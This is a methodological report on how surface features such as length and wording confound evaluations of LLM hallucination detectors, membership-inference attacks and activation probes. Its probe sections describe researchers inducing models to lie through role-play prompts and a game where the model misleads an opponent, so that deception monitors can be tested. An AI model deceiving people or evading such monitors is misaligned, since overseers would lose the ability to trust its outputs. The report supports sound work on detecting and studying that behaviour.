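*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores with a plain token count, using three models and four datasets. On RAGTruth, where human annotators marked claims that the supplied documents did not support, token count outperformed every uncertainty score for Llama-2-13B, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69 for the best of them. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

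Agnimo and colleagues then repeated the comparison within each fifth of the responses, grouped by length. Token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 because the responses being compared had similar lengths. The probability of the whole response stayed informative in every fifth for Mistral, but was near or below chance for both Llama models. A score based on attention weights rose from 0.50 to 0.77 across the fifths for Llama-2-13B and showed no such trend for Mistral. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that the scores do not depend on length in a consistent way, and that length cannot explain the performance of all of them. Only RAGTruth had enough variation in response length for this analysis, so the conclusion rests on one dataset.

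The two studies are compatible. In the first, some detectors tracked length closely, and a few length statistics nearly matched the best of them. In the second, several scores still ranked responses of similar length. When length predicts hallucination in a dataset, some detectors can therefore depend on it heavily while others don't.

### When length is a legitimate signal

RAGTruth counts a response as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, and longer responses have more places for one. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of being unsupported, 23% of five-sentence responses and 64% of twenty-sentence responses would contain an error. A reviewer can reasonably use length to decide which responses to check, but not to judge whether a model is less reliable per claim, because the error rate per sentence is the same in both groups.

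*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that response length predicted wrong answers to open-ended math problems with AUROCs of up to 0.965. Grading is unlikely to explain this result, because the paper used exact match, which largely removes the kind of length bias that ROUGE introduces. Length was also about as predictive for models that had not been trained to reason at length. On one set of 500 problems, the average AUROC was 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four others, and the highest value came from a model without such training. Earlier work had suggested that length becomes informative when models are trained this way. The paper attributes the disagreement to answer format, since response lengths barely vary on the knowledge and multiple-choice questions used in the earlier work.

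Even a legitimate signal can generalize poorly. In the study, the AUROC of length was lower on four other benchmarks than on those 500 problems for all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. For six of the models, the drop was larger than for any other signal tested. A detector whose performance depends heavily on length is likely to lose accuracy in the same way.

The length-only baseline is worth reporting even where nobody objects to using length. Counting tokens takes little compute, so a detector that needs ten sampled answers or access to activations should improve on length alone. Some detectors cannot measure the answer's length. On one benchmark, *HalluTracer* computes its score before the model writes the first token of its answer. The activations at that point could still encode a prediction of the length, and a baseline using the final length would help reveal this.

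### Membership inference as a precedent

Privacy researchers ran into this problem earlier in work on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data or a comparable set of texts they left out, so researchers assembled both sets afterwards, often using older texts as members and newer ones as non-members.

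Das and colleagues tested eight such datasets with "blind" attacks, which don't use the model. On each dataset, a blind attack beat the best published result. In WikiMIA, members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and non-members date from 2023 or later. A word-count model caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published attack caught 43.2%. An attack based only on the dates mentioned in each text caught 52.3%.

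Other cues were harder to foresee. One dataset used books from Project Gutenberg and matched the two classes on publication date. The site had changed the format of the notices at the start of its files, for example by ending a link in ".html" instead of ".htm". Using cues like this, a blind attack caught 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, against 18.8% for the published attack. With the formatting excluded, it caught 16.6%, which is still far above chance but below the published attack. For another dataset, the creators had trained a classifier to tell the classes apart and selected examples that were hard for it to classify. The classes still differed in rare characters, such as Cyrillic letters and non-breaking spaces, because the creators had machine-translated the non-members' captions.

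On four of the eight datasets, the blind attack won by less than four points, and the smallest margin was 0.2. Such narrow margins weaken the claim that the baselines are better, but they hardly affect the argument. If a method with no access to the model does as well as one with access, the benchmark gives no evidence about whether the second method extracts anything from the model. Better data was needed to settle that question.

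In *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues built matched sets of texts that were in a model's training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and drew the non-members from the same sources as the members. They then searched for sets of members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and total length, and in date and quality where those applied. A word-count model trained on the matched sets had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52 in all nine domains.

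With that baseline at chance, the best of 18 attacks had an average AUROC of 0.68, and the 15 that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. The best of those 15 was one of the oldest and simplest. The more effective attacks averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used in training, but 0.50 on a set of scientific papers. So some attacks extract real information about membership, mostly from a narrow kind of text. The matching is limited because the search directly minimised differences in word frequency, and a bag of words does not capture phrasing or word order.

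Shi and colleagues also built a version with the same non-members but randomly chosen members, which restored the differences between the classes. One attack's AUROC rose by 0.42 in one domain. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of an attack based on perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of an attack that also uses how well the text compresses fell by 0.31. A confound can therefore lower a working detector's score as well as raise a useless one's, so a score on confounded data is not an upper limit on what the detector can do.

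## Matching, stratifying and weighting examples

A length or word-count baseline can show that a benchmark's classes differ in surface features, but not how well the detector would perform if those features were the same across classes. Statisticians have developed several ways to make unlike groups comparable without collecting new data, and most of them can be applied to detectors.

### From treatments to labels

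Matching, stratifying and weighting come from causal inference, where a researcher estimates how a treatment affects an outcome without having chosen who received it. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) uses the example of smoking and life expectancy. Occupation may influence both whether people smoke and how long they live, so comparing all smokers with all non-smokers mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of occupation. Comparing smokers with non-smokers in the same occupation removes the part of the difference that is due to occupation.

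For a detector, the class label (deceptive or honest, for example) takes the place of the treatment, and the detector's score that of the outcome. Surface features such as length are the covariates, the variables on which the two groups should be alike. The aim is to estimate how much higher the detector scores deceptive texts than honest texts with the same surface features.

The analogy to causal studies is imperfect because they usually compare average outcomes, while AUROC compares the order of scores, so the formulas need small changes. The lie can also affect length, which makes length what Keith and colleagues call a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. In that case, adjusting for length removes real evidence of the lie.

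### Comparing within length groups

Suppose a researcher has 100 deceptive responses, of which 80 are long, and 100 honest ones, of which 20 are long. A detector either flags a response or doesn't, with these probabilities:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.1 |

It flags 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the deceptive responses and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22% of the honest ones. For a yes-or-no score, AUROC is ½ plus half the difference between these rates, which gives 0.78. A rule that flagged every long response would have an AUROC of 0.80.

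Stratification computes the AUROC separately within groups (strata) of similar length and averages the results:

AUROC_strat = Σ π_k AUROC_k

where π_k is the weight of stratum k. Among long responses the AUROC is ½ + (0.9 − 0.7)/2 = 0.60, and among short ones it is also 0.60, so the average is 0.60 whatever the weights. In real data the weights matter. A common choice is each stratum's share of the examples; another is its share of the positive–negative pairs that fall within a stratum. A stratum containing only one class has no AUROC and drops out.

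The gap between 0.78 and 0.60 comes from pairs of unequal length. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 64% pair a long deceptive response with a short honest one, and the AUROC for these is 0.90. Only 4% pair a short deceptive response with a long honest one, and the AUROC for these is 0.30. The remaining 32% compare responses of similar length.

Examples in the same stratum can still differ in length. If the "long" stratum covers 200 to 2,000 tokens, deceptive responses in it may still be longer than honest ones. For a normally distributed feature whose class means differ slightly, splitting the data at the median removes about 64% of the difference in means, and splitting it into five equal-sized groups removes about 90%. Narrower strata remove more of the difference but contain fewer examples of each class.

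Strata also let the researcher test whether the detector has any signal beyond length. The researcher shuffles the labels within each stratum, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling removes any link between label and score except the one due to length. In the example, the pooled AUROC after shuffling averages 0.716, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and about one shuffle in 400 reaches the observed 0.78. The detector therefore has a real but small signal beyond length. An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles labels across the whole dataset, would compare 0.78 with 0.50, and that difference includes length's contribution.

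### Building a matched subset

Matching selects examples so that the classes have the same distribution of the covariate. In histogram matching, the researcher sorts texts into bins by length and keeps equal numbers from each class in every bin. If bin b contains n₁b positives and n₀b negatives, the number of examples kept is

N = 2 Σ min(n₁b, n₀b)

In the example, each bin supplies 20 responses of each class, so 80 of the 200 remain. The detector flags 60% of the remaining deceptive responses and 40% of the remaining honest ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.60.

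This agrees with the stratified result because the detector gives only yes-or-no answers, but the two methods can disagree when scores are graded. For example, the detector from the previous section that combined length with an equally strong content signal scores 0.69 on a length-matched set but 0.76 among texts of the same length, because the matched set still contains pairs of unequal length. Stratification measures how well the detector ranks texts of equal length, while matching measures how well it would do on a collection in which length is unrelated to class.

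A researcher can also keep every deceptive response and reweight the honest ones to match their mix of lengths. Long honest responses then get a weight of 80/20 = 4 and short ones 20/80 = 0.25. The AUROC is again 0.60, but the detector now flags 58% of honest responses. Its false positive rate is 22%, 40% or 58%, depending on the mix of lengths, so a rate measured on matched data poorly predicts the rate in deployment.

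Coarsened exact matching extends the histogram to several features. The researcher divides each feature into bins, forms a cell for every combination of bins, and discards cells that lack either positives or negatives. Each positive gets a weight of 1, and each negative in cell c gets a weight of n₁c/n₀c, the number of positives in the cell divided by the number of negatives. Five features with five bins each make 3,125 cells, so a dataset of a few thousand texts will leave many cells empty or with only one class.

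Nearest-neighbour matching avoids bins by pairing each positive i with the most similar negative j. A common measure of similarity is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(i, j) = √((x_i − x_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x_i − x_j))

where x lists a text's surface features and S is their covariance matrix. Dividing by S puts the features on a common scale and keeps correlated features from counting twice. The researcher usually sets a caliper, a maximum distance beyond which an example goes unmatched. If the algorithm takes positives one at a time, an early one can use up the best partner for a later one, and *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* points out that the estimate therefore depends on the order of matching.

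Paired data allow a different metric, the share of pairs in which the detector scores the positive example above the negative one. This share can be much higher than the AUROC. For example, if both responses in a pair answer the same question, differences between questions cancel out, but a deployed detector usually has no paired response for comparison.

### Propensity scores and weights

Close agreement on every feature is rarely possible when there are many of them. The propensity score reduces them to one number:

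e(x) = P(positive | x)

Researchers usually estimate the propensity score with a logistic regression that predicts the label from the surface features, the same model used as a surface-feature baseline. Among texts with the same true propensity score, the features have the same distribution in both classes, so a detector that relied only on those features would have an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, the propensity score is 80/100 = 0.8 for long responses and 0.2 for short ones.

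The researcher can stratify on this score, match on it or turn it into weights. Inverse-probability weighting gives each positive a weight of 1/e and each negative 1/(1 − e), so texts that are unusual for their class count for more. The 80 long deceptive responses get 1.25 each and the 20 short ones get 5 each, which makes both groups' total weight 100. The honest responses balance in the same way. The AUROC then weights every positive–negative pair:

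AUROC_w = Σ w_i w_j c_ij / Σ w_i w_j

where i runs over positives, j runs over negatives, and c_ij is 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Here the result is 0.60 once more.

The method becomes unstable when a propensity score is close to 0 or 1. A negative with e = 0.99 gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual texts can determine the result. Overlap weights avoid this by giving positives a weight of 1 − e and negatives a weight of e. The negative above then gets 0.99, and no weight can exceed 1. In the example, each long deceptive response gets 0.2 and each short one gets 0.8, so the long and short deceptive groups each have a total weight of 16, as do the long and short honest groups.

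Overlap weights also balance the features exactly. When an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept has been fitted, with t = 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, every feature x satisfies Σ x(t − e) = 0. Separating the classes gives

Σ_positives (1 − e)x = Σ_negatives e·x

and the intercept makes the total weights equal too, so the weighted class means agree for every feature in the regression. This holds even if the regression is a poor model of the true probabilities, though it guarantees only equal means, not equal distributions.

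Weighting keeps all 200 responses, but unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 64 per class, compared with 100 before weighting and 40 after matching. Inverse-probability and overlap weights give the same figure because e(1 − e) is 0.16 in both length groups. In general, overlap weights emphasise texts whose class is hard to predict from surface features, so the result describes those texts more than the whole benchmark.

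### King and Nielsen's objection

Matching on the propensity score is the most popular of these methods in causal research, but King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that it often increases the imbalance it is supposed to reduce. Texts with quite different features can have the same propensity score. For example, a long response with no bullet points and a short one with many might both score 0.5. Matching on the score makes such differences average out across many pairs, as tossing a coin for each subject would, whereas matching on the features themselves makes each pair alike, as in an experiment that groups similar subjects before randomising within each group.

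Imbalance grows if the researcher keeps tightening the caliper after the classes are balanced. The remaining differences in propensity score are then mostly noise, so the procedure discards examples almost at random. In a random sample with n texts per class, the difference between class means has a standard deviation of √(2/n) in units of the feature's own standard deviation, which is 0.10 with 200 texts per class and 0.20 with 50. King and Nielsen call this growth in imbalance the "PSM paradox" (for propensity score matching). They add that imbalance makes results depend more on later modelling choices, and that researchers who pick among several estimates will bias the one they report, even if each estimate is unbiased.

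The main reply is that differences within matched pairs don't count as imbalance if they cancel over many pairs. Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, describes the ideal case, in which a study has measured and matched every confounder and researchers can regard the treatment as if it had been randomly assigned. On that view, differences within a pair are due to chance, and discarding pairs makes the average noisier without biasing it. Consistent with this view, *Applied comparison of large‐scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* found no imbalanced covariates among 50,391 after propensity matching in its full study population, though balance got worse in smaller subsamples.

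Both sides can be right, because a single small matched set can be badly unbalanced even if the method is correct on average. Many detector test sets have only a few hundred examples, so the warning applies to them. King and Nielsen exempt the use of propensity scores for weighting, stratification and regression adjustment. A few numerical features, such as length and the number of list items, are simple to match on directly, so there is little reason to match on the propensity score instead.

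### Checking balance and overlap

A balance table reports how far apart the classes are on each feature before and after adjustment. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference,

SMD = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation in each class. For the long/short indicator, the means are 0.8 and 0.2 and both standard deviations are √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the SMD is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The table below adds the detector's results to the balance figures.

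| Data | Long among deceptive | Long among honest | SMD | Deceptive flagged | Honest flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 responses | 80% | 20% | 1.5 | 78% | 22% | 0.78 |
| 80 matched responses | 50% | 50% | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| All 200, honest reweighted to deceptive lengths | 80% | 80% | 0 | 78% | 58% | 0.60 |
| All 200, overlap weights | 50% | 50% | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |

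Researchers commonly accept an SMD below 0.1 and a variance ratio near 1. *The role of women's empowerment in the uptake of maternal health services*, a typical applied study, uses both criteria but notes that there is no fixed rule. The variance ratio matters because two classes can have the same average length even if one contains both the shortest and the longest texts.

For detectors, an SMD of 0.1 is small but not negligible. Under the normal model used earlier in this report, it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.53. Twenty-five independent features, each just passing the threshold with an SMD of 0.1, would together give an SMD of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.64, so it is worth retraining the surface-feature baseline on the matched data. If its AUROC on held-out examples is still well above 0.5, the features jointly separate the classes even though each one passes the threshold in the balance table.

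The threshold can also be too strict for small samples. With 40 texts per class, the difference on a feature not used in the matching would exceed 0.1 by chance about 65% of the time, even if the populations were identical. With 1,000 per class, it would do so about 3% of the time. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* suggests comparing the observed differences with the range expected by chance.

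None of these methods can compare texts that have no counterpart in the other class. The overlap condition requires 0 < e(x) < 1 wherever there are data. CoSafe violates this condition completely because turn count alone separates its classes, so no weighting could have made them comparable. Rubin (2001) advises that when the groups in an observational study are too far apart, it may be wisest to abandon the comparison and look for better data.

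Partial overlap is harder to handle. A researcher can drop texts with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the result then applies only to the texts that remain. If only 5% of the benchmark remains, a good AUROC on those texts is little evidence of performance on the other 95%.

### Choosing features, and the trouble with text

A feature belongs in the adjustment if it differs between the classes, could affect the detector's score and does not determine the label. Length, list formatting and final punctuation usually qualify. A feature that differs between the classes but doesn't affect the detector's score needn't be matched, and matching on it leaves fewer usable examples.

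Adjusting for some features introduces bias. Suppose researchers compare only responses that a judge has flagged, and the judge reacts to both deception and awkward wording. The honest responses in that group will tend to be awkward, because their wording is usually what made the judge flag them. A detector that responds to awkwardness will then look worse than it is, even though wording did not differ between the classes in the full data. Causal researchers call a variable like the judge's flag a collider. Reporting results with and without adjustment for a mediator, such as the extra length that a lie may require, at least shows how much the results depend on that choice.

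Researchers should choose their matching settings, such as the caliper, before looking at the detector's results. King and Nielsen note that specialists in matching uniformly advise against consulting the outcome while matching. A researcher who tries ten calipers and reports the one with the highest AUROC has selected a sample that favors the detector.

Matching on wording is harder than matching on numerical features, because almost no two texts contain the same words. It requires a numerical summary of each text, such as word counts, topics or a language model's embedding, and a measure of the distance between summaries. Mozer, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, used clinical notes from 2,625 intensive-care patients as well as 45 structured measurements. They found that simple counts of words and short phrases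 suited their purpose better than embeddings from a model trained on clinical text.

Weld, West and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, tested how well such adjustments work. They inserted posts about illness and similar events into real Reddit and Twitter histories, then assigned treatments and outcomes with known probabilities, so they knew the true effect. Eight of nine methods found a significant effect when the true average effect was zero. When they reduced the overlap between the groups, the propensity models predicted treatment more accurately, but the estimated effects became less accurate. A very accurate propensity model usually means that the groups have little in common. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, likewise found that a more accurate text classifier did not necessarily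 give a better causal estimate.

Matching on text is harder for detectors than for medical studies, where the notes describe the patient and the outcome, such as survival, is separate from them. The text a detector classifies contains both the surface features and the evidence for the label. A summary that captured everything about a harmful request would also capture its harmfulness, so no harmless request could match it. The researcher therefore has to decide which words are form and which are content, and no statistical procedure can make that decision for words like "bomb" or "counterfeit".

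Keith and colleagues recommend having people read the matched pairs, a check that few other kinds of high-dimensional data allow. A reader might notice that every deceptive text in a length-matched set begins with a role-playing instruction, which a balance table would not show unless someone had thought to include it.

### Equal lengths in studies of language models

Strict matching can remove nearly all of a dataset. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-0.6B to tell reasoning problems from factual recall questions. The design is the same as for a safety probe, although the task is not about safety. Nabi first compared competition mathematics problems with short factual questions, and length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing problems and questions of nearly identical length left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe with 1,024 inputs.

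Nabi then added two more datasets and matched the classes by length, using bins 10 tokens wide. This reduced the 97,477 examples left after removing duplicates to a balanced set of 400.

| Classifier on the 400 matched examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length only | 0.66 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 0.99 |
| Probe | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 0.48 |

The AUROC of 0.66 for length is surprisingly high for a length-matched set. If both classes have the same number of examples in every bin, pairs from different bins contribute an average AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the excess must come from pairs within the same bin. Those would have to make up at least about a third of all pairs to bring the total to 0.66. Most of the matched prompts were probably short enough to fall into a few bins, where a difference of 10 tokens is large. Narrower bins would have helped, though matching would then have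 discarded more examples. Regression on length, the subject of the next section, could remove some of the remaining effect.

Wording is the larger problem, because matching on length left the differences in vocabulary almost unchanged, and mathematics problems are easy to recognise from their vocabulary. Nabi therefore claims only that the probe separates these two groups of tasks, not that it has found a general direction for reasoning. Matching on word frequencies as well might have supported a stronger claim, but TF-IDF already separated the groups with a score of 0.99, so few comparable examples would have been left.

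Stratification gave a more favourable result for a detector of hallucinated tool calls. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) trained the Latent Critic, an add-on for a language model, to detect when the model calls a tool with details the user never supplied, such as an invented travel date. They compared it with a separate judge model of similar size trained on the same examples, and divided the test calls into four equal groups by length.

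| Length in characters | Share hallucinated | Critic AUROC | Judge AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The critic scored higher than the judge in every quartile, but its lead of 0.012 in the third was smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Among the longest tenth of calls, the critic scored 0.865 and the judge 0.803, but this comparison uses only 31 examples. The judge's mistakes were also more strongly correlated with the length of the arguments than the critic's were, though the correlation was weak at 0.17.

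Vijayvargiya and Lokesh conclude that length does not confound the critic's advantage. Their results support this, but the test was not very demanding. Given the share of hallucinated calls in each length quartile, the quartile alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59, so length could not have explained much of a score near 0.97. They also tested a stronger alternative explanation, that the critic simply checked whether each value appeared in the conversation. A rule based on such matches had an AUROC of 0.67.

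A researcher who can generate new text may not need to discard anything. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, equalised lengths by padding the shorter prompts. The study proposes a signature of deception called residual rank, which measures how much of the variation in a model's activations lies outside its eight strongest directions. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix of activations, from largest to smallest, then

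RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / Σσ_i

The matrix has one row per token, so this measure depends on length. A text of eight tokens or fewer has a residual rank of zero, and longer texts allow more variation. Nyoma's lies came from role-playing instructions that were longer than the plain questions used for honest answers, so length alone might have produced the signature.

To test this, Nyoma took 20 geographical facts and padded the start of each honest prompt with repeated "Note:" tokens until it was as long as the corresponding lie prompt. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, padding raised the average residual rank of the honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap to the lies' average of 0.238. The lie still had the higher residual rank for all 20 facts, and the AUROC stayed at 1.0.

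This is good evidence that the number of tokens does not explain the whole difference, but Nyoma goes further and attributes the remaining gap to deception. The prompts still differed in wording, since one set contained instructions to play a role in a story and the other contained only a question. Repeating a single word probably adds less variety to the activations than an instruction of the same length would. And 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level.

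Another experiment in the study controls better for wording. Nyoma put the model in a game where it had to either mislead an opponent or help a teammate, with prompts of nearly equal length. Residual rank again separated every lie from its truthful counterpart, on 24 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini. The prompts still gave different instructions, so the measure could be responding to the instruction to mislead rather than to the lie itself.

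Padding can also introduce a new difference between the classes, because only one class contains the filler. Nyoma trained deception probes on one model and tested them on another. With padded honest prompts, probes still transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUROC for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. If padding had only removed a useful length cue, the AUROC would have fallen towards 0.5, not 0. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, and Nyoma leaves open whether the original transfer depended on length or the padding disrupted a probe that worked.

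## Removing length and format by regression

Unlike matching, regression keeps every example. It estimates how a score changes with length or format and subtracts the estimated change. The researcher has to assume a shape for the relationship, usually a straight line, and the correction will be inaccurate if that shape is wrong.

### Taking length out of a score

Let s be a detector's score and L the length of the text. The simplest adjustment fits

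s = a + bL + e

by least squares over all the examples and uses the residual e as the new score. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* made an adjustment of this kind to its log-likelihood ratios.

This version can penalise a detector that ignores length. If positives are longer and also score higher, score and length rise together across the dataset because both are correlated with the label. The fitted slope b is then positive, and the subtraction lowers the scores of positives more than those of negatives. If ρ is the correlation between length and label, the gap between the two classes' mean scores shrinks to 1 − ρ² times its original size.

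The table shows the effect on a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 whose scores do not depend on length within either class, assuming normal distributions and equal numbers of positives and negatives.

| Length gap in standard deviations | AUROC of length alone | Share of the score gap left | Detector's AUROC after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 94% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 80% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 50% | 0.63 |
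| 3 | 0.98 | 31% | 0.58 |

Adding the label to the regression avoids this problem:

s = a + bL + cy + e

where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The slope b now measures how the score changes with length among examples of the same class, and the researcher subtracts only bL. For the detector in the table, b is zero and the AUROC stays at 0.76. For the earlier example of a detector that combined length with an equally strong content signal, the subtraction leaves the content signal alone. Its AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.76. A drop under the first regression is therefore weak evidence that a detector used length, and a drop under the second is better evidence.

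Both versions assume that the score changes by the same amount for every extra token. This assumption suits a score that adds up token scores, but a score that takes the highest token score rises roughly with the logarithm of length. A straight line fitted to these maximum scores overcorrects the shortest and longest texts and undercorrects those in between. Regressing on the logarithm of length, or fitting a curve, reduces the error.

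### Partial correlation

A partial correlation applies the same idea to two variables at once. It is the correlation between x and y after regression has removed z from both:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) used partial correlation to test whether length explained the weak agreement between human raters and two judge models. Nine people and both judges scored 300 answers written by a small GPT-2 model. The correlation between score and length was 0.159 for the human raters, 0.091 for the Llama-3-8B judge and −0.108 for the Qwen2.5-7B judge. Controlling for length lowered the Llama judge's agreement with people from 0.275 to 0.265, but raised the Qwen judge's from 0.340 to 0.364. The Qwen judge's agreement rose because it tended to give longer answers lower scores, while people gave them slightly higher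 ones. The product of the two length correlations is therefore negative, and subtracting it increases the result. With correlations this weak, no linear adjustment for length could have changed much, which supports Tiwari's conclusion that length does not explain the disagreement.

The choice of control variable determines which question a partial correlation answers. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a measure of confidence for detecting wrong answers to factual questions. It uses the entropy H of the model's probabilities for the 100 likeliest first tokens of the answer:

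φ = 1 − H / log 100

Across three models and two question sets, φ had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that samples ten more answers and compares their meanings. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so φ might have been tracking length. Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness, not length, which shows whether confidence still varies with length among answers that are equally right or wrong.

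| Questions | Model | Correlation of φ with length | After controlling for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | −0.11 | −0.05 |

Each row uses 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. The remaining correlations on PopQA are indistinguishable from zero. Llama and Mistral still have correlations clearly different from zero on TriviaQA, which Gabriel and Wang list as a limitation.

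The remaining correlation is probably too small to explain the detector's performance. Llama's AUROC of 0.794 on TriviaQA corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. If wrong answers were half a standard deviation longer, a within-class correlation of −0.18 would account for only about 0.09 standard deviations of that gap. Answer length also cannot have affected φ directly, because the model computes φ before it generates the rest of the answer. A shared cause is more likely, such as questions that both raise the model's uncertainty and lengthen its answers.

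### Residualising activations

For a probe, researchers can apply the correction before training. They regress each activation dimension h_j on a vector f of format features, such as length and the number of answer options:

h_j = a_j + b_j·f + r_j

and train the probe on the residuals r. They should fit this regression on the training examples only and apply the same coefficients to the test examples, so that no information from the test set leaks into the correction.

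In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) did this with 444 programming tasks. A probe used Qwen3-4B's activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.881 |
| Activations with prompt length regressed out | 0.842 |
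| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Three nonlinear models given only the prompt length did no better than 0.657, so a nonlinear effect of length is unlikely to explain the probe's 0.842. The small drop from 0.881 to 0.842 overstates how much the probe uses length, because Di Cicco's regression left out the label. Under the normal model behind the first table, even a probe that ignored length would have fallen to about 0.86. The probe could still be relying on other surface features of the prompts, such as topic.

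*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used a different method to remove length from probes for specious methodology. When the researchers tested the probes on a domain not used in training, removing length lowered the average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79. The example templates had unequal lengths in some domains, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.94 in one domain and 0.49 in another.

The 0.79 may still partly reflect length. The researchers found the weights that best predicted length from the activations and projected out the direction those weights define. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that a projection hides a category from every linear classifier only if it removes the directions in which the activations covary with that category. The same algebra applies to length. When activation dimensions are correlated, as they usually are, the direction that best predicts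 length differs from the direction in which the activations covary with it. Removing only the predictive direction can therefore leave length partly predictable from the activations.

### When the source is the label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, applied residualising to a much more heavily confounded dataset. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. (Abduction means choosing the best explanation for some observations.) They took 250 items for each type, each from a single benchmark:

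| Reasoning type | Source | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | 2 |

A linear probe on the activations at layer 32 identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, to remove the effects of the source dataset, the number of options and the response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the original separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

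The conclusion does not follow, because the source variable was the label. Every LogiQA item was deductive and every deductive item came from LogiQA, and the other two types followed the same pattern. When a least-squares regression includes an indicator for each source, its residuals sum to zero within each source:

Σ r_i = 0, summing over the items i from one source

Each source is also a reasoning type, so all three types have the same mean residual. *LEACE* proves that when all classes have the same mean, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so equal means give equal average outputs. Under a convex loss, variation around that average can only raise the expected loss. A linear probe on these residuals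 should therefore perform at about chance, whatever the model represents.

Suppose the model had one activation that was 1 for deductive problems and 0 for all others, regardless of wording or format. Regression on the source would predict this activation perfectly, leaving a residual of zero for every item. A probe on the residuals would find nothing, even though the model represented deductive reasoning as clearly as possible. In the earlier formula, the correlation ρ is 1, so 1 − ρ² is 0 and none of the gap remains.

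Ridge regression gives nearly the same result. For balanced classes with n items each, a penalty λ on the source indicators leaves at most λ/(n + λ) of each class's deviation from the overall mean. With λ = 1, a common default, and n = 250, this is at most 0.4%. The probe for the source dataset also fell to about 33.5%, but this adds no independent evidence because that probe predicted the same three groups under other names.

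Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source in their regression may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work. Their other results suggest that the narrower regression would not reduce accuracy to chance. When they kept only the two four-option datasets, the probe remained nearly perfect, so it could classify without using the number of options. They also report that a classifier using only the number of options had 33.3% accuracy, which looks like an error. Such a classifier could label every two-option item and half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 67%.

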